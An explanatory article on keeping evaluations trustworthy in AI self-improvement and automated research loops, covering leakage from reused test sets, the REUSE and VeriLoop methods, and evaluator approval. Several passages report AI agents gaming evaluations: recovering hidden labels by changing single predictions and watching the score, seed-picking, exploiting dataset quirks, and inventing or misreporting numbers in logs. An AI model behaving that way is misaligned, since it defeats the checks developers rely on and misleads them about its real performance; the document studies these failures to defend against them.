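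An anchor becomes less reliable each time a loop uses it, even if the agent never sees its contents. One cause is that some versions happen to suit the anchor's questions and look better than they are, and a loop that keeps the best-looking version selects for this luck. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), loops that selected versions on 16 questions raised their scores on those questions by 12.5 points. Their real performance ended 0.6 points below where it started, a difference small enough to be chance.

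An agent can also learn the answers from the verdicts alone. Suppose an anchor has 100 yes-or-no questions, and the agent can read the questions but not the answers. The harness accepts any new set of answers that scores no worse than the current one. The agent starts with random guesses and changes each one in turn. If the harness accepts a change, the new answer is right, and if it rejects it, the old one was right. After 100 verdicts, the agent has a perfect score but has learned nothing that would help with other questions.

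If the agent can't see the questions, it learns more slowly, but each verdict still selects for changes that suit this particular anchor. Allowing some slack also helps, because a change to one answer would then always pass and reveal nothing. An agent can get around the slack by changing many answers at once.

Machine-learning competitions faced this problem years ago because competitors could submit repeatedly to a public leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed releasing a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a clear margin. The possible error on an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder's guaranteed error limit grows with the cube root of the logarithm of that number. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions therefore multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's possible error by 10 and the Ladder's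 limit by about 1.26.

This method slows leakage but does not stop it. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack on the method by a competitor with unlimited submissions. The attacker adds one variable at a time to a model and keeps each one that improves the released score. The researchers had shuffled the hidden answers, so no variable could really predict them, but the attack still found ten that matched by chance.

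### Counting the possible histories

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to self-improvement loops. If the agent learns only which changes the harness accepted, the anchor can influence the agent's next proposal only through that list of decisions. A developer can count the possible lists and require enough evidence to cover all of them.

Most lists carry little information because acceptances are rare. With one proposal per round, 199 accept-or-reject decisions could in principle form $2^{199}$ different lists, but only about 1.3 million of these contain exactly three acceptances. A list with three acceptances therefore carries about 20 bits of information, out of a possible 199.

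Their method, called REUSE, sets a limit $\alpha$ on the chance of accepting even one false improvement in the whole run. In round $t$, after $p$ acceptances and with $K$ proposals per round, each comparison may use only this share of the limit:

$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}$$

The binomial coefficient counts the rounds in which the earlier acceptances could have happened, and the powers of $K$ account for the choice of proposal. The other terms spread the limit over the run. The harness then uses only the tasks where one version succeeds and the other fails, and calculates how likely the new version's lead would be if the two were equally good.

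The required evidence grows quickly. If $\alpha$ is 5%, there is one proposal per round, and half of each share goes to this test, a new version that never loses has to win 8 of these tasks in the first round. In round 200, after three acceptances, it has to win 46. A loop that runs long enough will therefore stop detecting small improvements unless the developer provides a larger anchor.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on agents that tuned a program for classifying land cover. Each run had 200 rounds with up to eight proposals in each, and the anchor had 2,000 examples:

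| Acceptance rule | Acceptances per run | False improvements in 30 runs | Final gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on the anchor | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| 5% error limit for each proposal | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| 5% limit divided equally over the run | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

An error limit for each proposal, like the one in *PACE* (2026), doesn't limit errors over a whole run. In 200 rounds with one worthless proposal each, a 5% limit would allow about ten false acceptances on average. Dividing the limit equally among the rounds avoids this but makes every test so strict that the loop rejects most real improvements.

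The simplest rule accepted 75 false improvements, yet its final accuracy was as good as REUSE's. Most of its mistakes evidently did little harm in this experiment. They would matter more if a change could damage something the anchor doesn't measure, or if a developer needed to prove each change was an improvement. The guarantee also assumes that the agent learns nothing else from the anchor, so one exposed log would invalidate it.

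### How much leakage happens in practice

These limits describe the worst case, and real research agents may leak much less. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) observe that machine-learning researchers have reused benchmarks for years with surprisingly little overfitting. They suggest that successful methods are usually simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room for details that suit only one set of questions.

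Researchers tested whether an agent's method depended on quirks of the benchmark by giving a fresh agent the training data and a very short description of the method. If the fresh agent could match the original result, the method probably did not depend on those quirks. When the researchers deliberately caused overfitting, a fresh agent could not reproduce the results from a short description. A developer could use the same test on a suspicious improvement before accepting it.

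An agent that searches for leaks is a harder case. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, attacked a hidden evaluation and could exploit it using only the numerical scores it returned. Each of four defenses kept the attack within the limit they had calculated: drawing a fresh sample of questions each time, rounding the scores, releasing them only after clear improvements, and releasing a score only once.

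The size of the anchor also matters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that hides some test cases from its agents and reports only the overall pass rate. Most of its hidden sets had four to eight cases, so a single case could change the result by 12 to 25 points. In the largest set, which had 19 cases, the pass rate rose by 10.5 points, about the same as on the visible cases. The researchers treat this as evidence of real improvement, although the rise came from passing only two more cases.

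### Authorising a new evaluator

Changing the evaluator is riskier than changing the agent, because it affects every later decision about what to keep. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the evidence for accepting one generation may not be valid for the next if the evaluator has changed.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends separating the power to propose a change from the power to approve it. The approval has to come from an authority that the proposed change can't modify or replace. If an agent could edit the program that checks approvals, it could approve its own evaluator. A developer could organise the process like this:

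1. The agent or another model proposes a new evaluator and lists the cases that the old one got wrong. It has no permission to install the new one.
2. The harness tests both evaluators on an anchor that neither the agent nor the proposer has seen. The anchor should include recent work by the agent, with labels from people. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) describes an image-editing system that compares its evaluator with human scores before using it in training.
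3. The developer runs the loop for a short time under each evaluator and compares the agents that each one keeps. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) recommends this kind of evidence because an evaluator can drift towards changes that pass its own checks but increase physical risk.
4. A person or service outside the loop signs the hash of the approved version and adds it to the record of where the tests came from. From then on, the harness accepts only verdicts that carry this hash.
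5. The harness switches evaluators between epochs and rescores any saved work it still needs. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a system for driving and robot navigation that goes further and restarts training from a common base after revising its judges.
6. The developer keeps the old evaluator and the agent's last checkpoint under it, in case the new one turns out to be worse.

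If the developer's goals change, for example so that readable code matters more than fast code, a good new evaluator will disagree with the old anchor, and the second step will penalise it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* asks developers to distinguish such authorised changes from unauthorised drift. The safest way is to revise the anchor first, as a separate decision made by people, and only then look for an evaluator that fits it. If both changed at once, the developer would have nothing fixed to compare them with.

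A person could review each of the 11 replacements in the DeepSWE run, but not thousands in a faster loop. The developer can instead approve the anchor and the replacement rule once, then let the harness apply them automatically. The agent must not be able to edit either, and the developer still has to renew the anchor before repeated use makes it unreliable.

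## Research loops in which AI systems review one another

An anchor needs cases with known answers, which research may not have, because nobody can write a hidden test for a claim that nobody has checked. Many research loops therefore use another AI system as the evaluator. This reviewer reads the work and returns a critique or a decision to accept or reject it. The harness uses this output to determine, for example, whether an experiment continues or a result joins a shared record.

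On task 17, the patch is the whole submission, but the reviewer of a research claim has to examine the data, the code that processed it, the logs of each run and the text that describes the result. If the agent reruns an experiment after the review and overwrites the log, the acceptance refers to evidence that no longer exists. The harness should freeze all these files before the review, and the signed verdict should include a hash that covers them.

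Many research systems don't publish the records needed to reproduce their runs. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that carry out some or all of a research project. They found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the necessary random seeds or execution records. Nine of the 24 worked in a closed loop, and only one of those had an externally validated check inside its loop. That system predates language-model agents.

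### From a log entry to a number in a paper

An example from Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLoop*, shows how many steps can lie behind one number. An agent's report gave a range of 0.9965 to 0.9985 for a classifier's accuracy. The log of the final test recorded 25 errors in 10,000 cases, which is an accuracy of 0.9975. The range itself wasn't in the log, but the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval reproduces it:

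$$0.9975 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9975 \times 0.0025}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.9975 \pm 0.0010$$

Each step from the data to the reviewer's verdict needs its own check:

| Link | What can go wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Data to code | The script tunes the classifier on the test cases | Hashes of the data files and a record of which files the script opened |
| Code to log | The script prints a fixed number instead of measuring one | A scan of the code, or a second run with the same seed |
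| Log to accuracy | The agent copies the number wrongly or edits the log | A search for the number in a log that the agent can't change |
| Accuracy to range | The agent uses the wrong formula | Recalculation |
| Numbers to claim | The text claims more than the numbers support | A reviewer who reads both |
| Claim to verdict | The reviewer accepted an earlier draft | A signed verdict with a hash of all the files |

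The harness has to record the program's output where the agent can't alter it, because a hash would only preserve whatever the agent had written. Even then, the program may print an invented number.

*Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a standard record for claims that agents pass to one another, with a different check for each of four types of claim. For a measurement, such as an accuracy figure, the checker fetches the log and compares the number with it. For an inference, such as a calculated range, the checker repeats the calculation. For a citation, such as a comparison with a published result, the checker fetches the source and looks for the quoted passage. For an analogy, such as a claim that one dataset resembles a known one, the checker recomputes the similarity.

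Kadaboina separates the record of a decision from the decision's correctness. The record can show that a doctor's report quotes the right laboratory value, but not that the diagnosis is right. The proposal also doesn't prevent an agent from inventing a source at an address it controls. This is a serious gap for research agents, since they often produce the logs they cite.

### How VeriLoop checks a report

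VeriLoop automates several of these checks. The first layer uses ordinary programs that take milliseconds and need no language model:

- A claim ledger stores each claim's wording, the planned measurements and the hashes of the logs that support it. It refuses to mark a claim as supported if the agent changed the wording after the latest evidence arrived.
- A number tracer looks up the report's decimals in the logs. It also notices if a loss of 1.4 points in the log becomes a gain of 1.4 in the report, or if a number comes from a different log than the one cited.
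- A code scanner looks for results written directly into a script, made-up data that replaces a missing file, and choices based on test results.

Parts of the ledger rely on the agent's own statements. For example, the agent declares whether it used the test data to choose a model, so an agent that did could deny it.

The second layer is a language-model auditor that can read the files but not change them. It receives the code, logs, report and a list of possible defects, but not the author's summary of the work, which might persuade it to overlook a problem. VeriLoop blocks the report if either layer flags a problem.

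The auditor is necessary because some errors leave all the records consistent with one another. In one report, a script divided the errors in part of the data by the size of the whole dataset, which made every reported error measure wrong. The script ran normally, the log recorded its output and the report copied the log. The log and the report were therefore authentic, and only a reviewer that understood the calculation could find the mistake.

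### The cost of strict blocking

Yang and colleagues tested VeriLoop on 16 frozen research projects, seven of them defective. Claude Haiku had written half of them and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the other half. Each language model reviewed every project three times, and the table counts its majority verdict:

| Reviewer | Defective projects blocked (of 7) | Clean projects passed (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
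| First layer alone | 5 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 6 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku | 7 | 9 |
| Codex | 7 | 9 |
| First layer and Codex, either can block | 7 | 7 |

Giving the first layer a veto reduced the share of clean projects that passed from 100% to 77.8%. The first layer blocked one project because its accuracy range wasn't in any log. It blocked another because the report described a result as 1.4598 points below the comparison, while the log had −1.4598.

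The veto caught nothing that Codex had missed, so its benefit here was lower cost. It stopped five defective projects before anyone paid for a review, although one of those stops was partly luck. That project's report contained a wrong total, but the first layer still blocked it after the researchers corrected the total, because it couldn't trace 28 other numbers that were in converted units.

Yang and colleagues recommend blocking a report immediately when the code scanner finds a problem, but passing the number tracer's warnings to the auditor as evidence. Strict blocking is more reasonable if the developer requires agents to log every number they calculate, because an agent could then fix the missing range by adding a line to its script. But in a training loop that gives every blocked report a reward of zero, strict blocking would penalise honest work.

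The sample is too small to establish how reliable the auditor is, because finding seven of seven defects is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 65%. The researchers had planted five of the seven defects, and every language model found all five. They also wrote the labels themselves, and after an internal audit they changed the label of the project with the accuracy range, which they had originally counted as defective. Under the original label, Codex would have missed one of eight defects.

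They then ran the number tracer and code scanner on 18 new reports, none of which contained a defect, so the test measured false alarms but not detection. The code scanner raised no false alarms, and the tracer wrongly flagged 2 of 289 numbers. Those two numbers were in different reports, so a rule that blocked any report with a flagged number would have blocked 11% of the reports.

In three of seven showcase papers from AI-Researcher, another group's automated research system, the first layer also found 25 results that the published logs didn't support. One paper reported a score of up to 0.1226 on a measure whose highest logged value was 0.0693. The check can't show whether the agent invented the higher score or its developers left out a log.

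### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Some research questions do have a score. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem of this kind. The task was to train a strong model using only labels from a much weaker one, as a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure was the performance gap recovered:

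$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{trained student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, a student trained on correct labels reaches 80%, and the student trained on the teacher's labels reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

The agents worked in separate sandboxes and shared findings and code through a forum and a common store. The researchers removed all correct labels from the sandboxes. An agent sent its predictions to a remote service, which returned the PGR. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a set of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

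The remote service protected the answers from direct access, but the agents found several ways around the intended problem:

- On mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak teacher.
- On coding problems, agents ran the programs against tests to find out which were correct. They also worked out which solutions came from the same language model, and which of these groups contained more correct ones.
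- Agents tried many random seeds, kept the one that scored best and used the resulting model to train the next.
- Agents changed the prediction for a single test case and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. They did this for the five cases they were least sure of.

Extracting labels this way is a practical example of the leak through an anchor's verdicts. The remote service scored every submission correctly, so signing its scores would not have prevented any of these shortcuts. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With a looser limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and used the same shortcuts.

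Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the company detected and disqualified the entries that used shortcuts, but doesn't explain how. It recommends using evaluations that the agents can't tamper with and having people inspect both the results and the methods. Wen and colleagues didn't predict any of the shortcuts, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Testing on harder examples of the same task didn't expose the shortcuts, because methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also worked on those examples.

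The researchers therefore took two methods developed on the chat data and tried them on the mathematics and coding tasks. The better one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline for coding. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. These figures are better evidence than the 0.97, since the agents had received unlimited feedback on the chat test. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, one of the top methods gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues think the method may have been used poorly in the trial, but also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models.

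In a later project, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery, while largely preserving the model's general abilities. The improvements carried over to a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, which makes it less likely that the gains were specific to the original tests.

### Different names, similar mistakes

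Sender records or attestation can confirm that two reviews came from different reviewers, but not that the reviewers will make different mistakes. The reviewers may be copies of one model, or separate models trained on the same data or on each other's output. A reviewer may also give higher scores to work written in the style of its own model family, even when it isn't told who wrote the work.

When Anthropic's nine agents, all copies of one model, received the same instructions, they soon concentrated on a few ideas, such as having a model train on its own predictions. They progressed much faster when each had a different starting direction, even a vague one. Varied instructions might also help reviewers, though this experiment measured only the variety of the agents' research ideas.

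Yang and colleagues cite Song (2026), who measured review directly in 900 sessions on 30 pieces of work. A single review by a different model was not consistently better than one by the same model, but combining the two kinds of review raised the share of defects found from 42.7% to 56.7%.

The gain is smaller than two independent reviewers would give. If each found 42.7% of the defects and their misses were unrelated, together they would find

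$$1 - (1 - 0.427)^2 = 67.2\%$$

The shortfall may come from shared blind spots, from defects that are hard for any model to catch, or from one reviewer being weaker than the other. A developer can look for overlap by planting known defects and counting how often both reviewers miss the same one. A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each wrongly rejects 5% of good work and either can block it, together they may reject almost 10%.

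VeriLoop's results don't settle whether the second reviewer should come from another family. Codex did as well reviewing its own projects as reviewing Claude Haiku's, but the comparison covers only four defective projects by Codex and three by Haiku. Haiku wrote the script with the wrong divisor and found the error in all six of its reviews, three of which included the author's summary. Claude Sonnet, a different model from the same family, missed it in all six.

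The experiment also gives no clear support for hiding the author's summary. Showing it to the reviewers changed none of the majority verdicts from Haiku or Sonnet, although a sample of 16 projects could easily miss a small effect. Withholding the summary is still a sensible precaution, because it has no downside and training an agent against the reviewer would reward persuasive summaries.

### When a reviewer can't judge the question

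A correctly identified and independent reviewer may still be bad at reviewing. This matters most at the start of a project, when there are no logs to check and the reviewer must decide which idea to fund. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that without a reliable check at this stage, research agents may scale up flawed methods. Their SoundnessBench uses 1,099 real research proposals to test whether models can recognise such flaws.

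*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs in which one researcher was confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

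The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher's preference on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other experts. Guessing would give 50% on average, but with 92 pairs, luck could shift that by about ten points either way. Fable 5 was therefore only just above chance, and all the other models scored within the range that guessing could produce.

Baig and colleagues identified two causes of error. Changing the order of the proposals moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs that shared a question, but there were only 18 such pairs. A model's preference for its own family's writing can't explain its choices here, because the same model wrote both proposals in every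 pair.

The benchmark measures agreement with experts, not whether a proposal would have led to good research. The experts often disagreed. Before discussion, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. The 77% figure applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected for a clear preference. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models used little text for reasoning and couldn't search the web. More time might change both figures. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer, but most of the other models tested this way showed no consistent gain.

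The same kind of model can therefore be a useful auditor and a poor judge of ideas. In VeriLoop, the reviewers compared existing code, logs and text, and found most of the defects. In TASTE, reviewers had to predict which work would be worth doing. A developer should test a reviewer on the kind of decision it will make, and store the result with the reviewer's identity so that the harness can give its approval the right weight.

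Anthropic suggests that agents may not need good judgement about ideas if they can cheaply try very many of them. This approach worked for weak-to-strong supervision because each attempt got a score that people could later test on new data. Most alignment problems have no single measure of success, so a loop that works on them still needs somebody who can recognise a good result.
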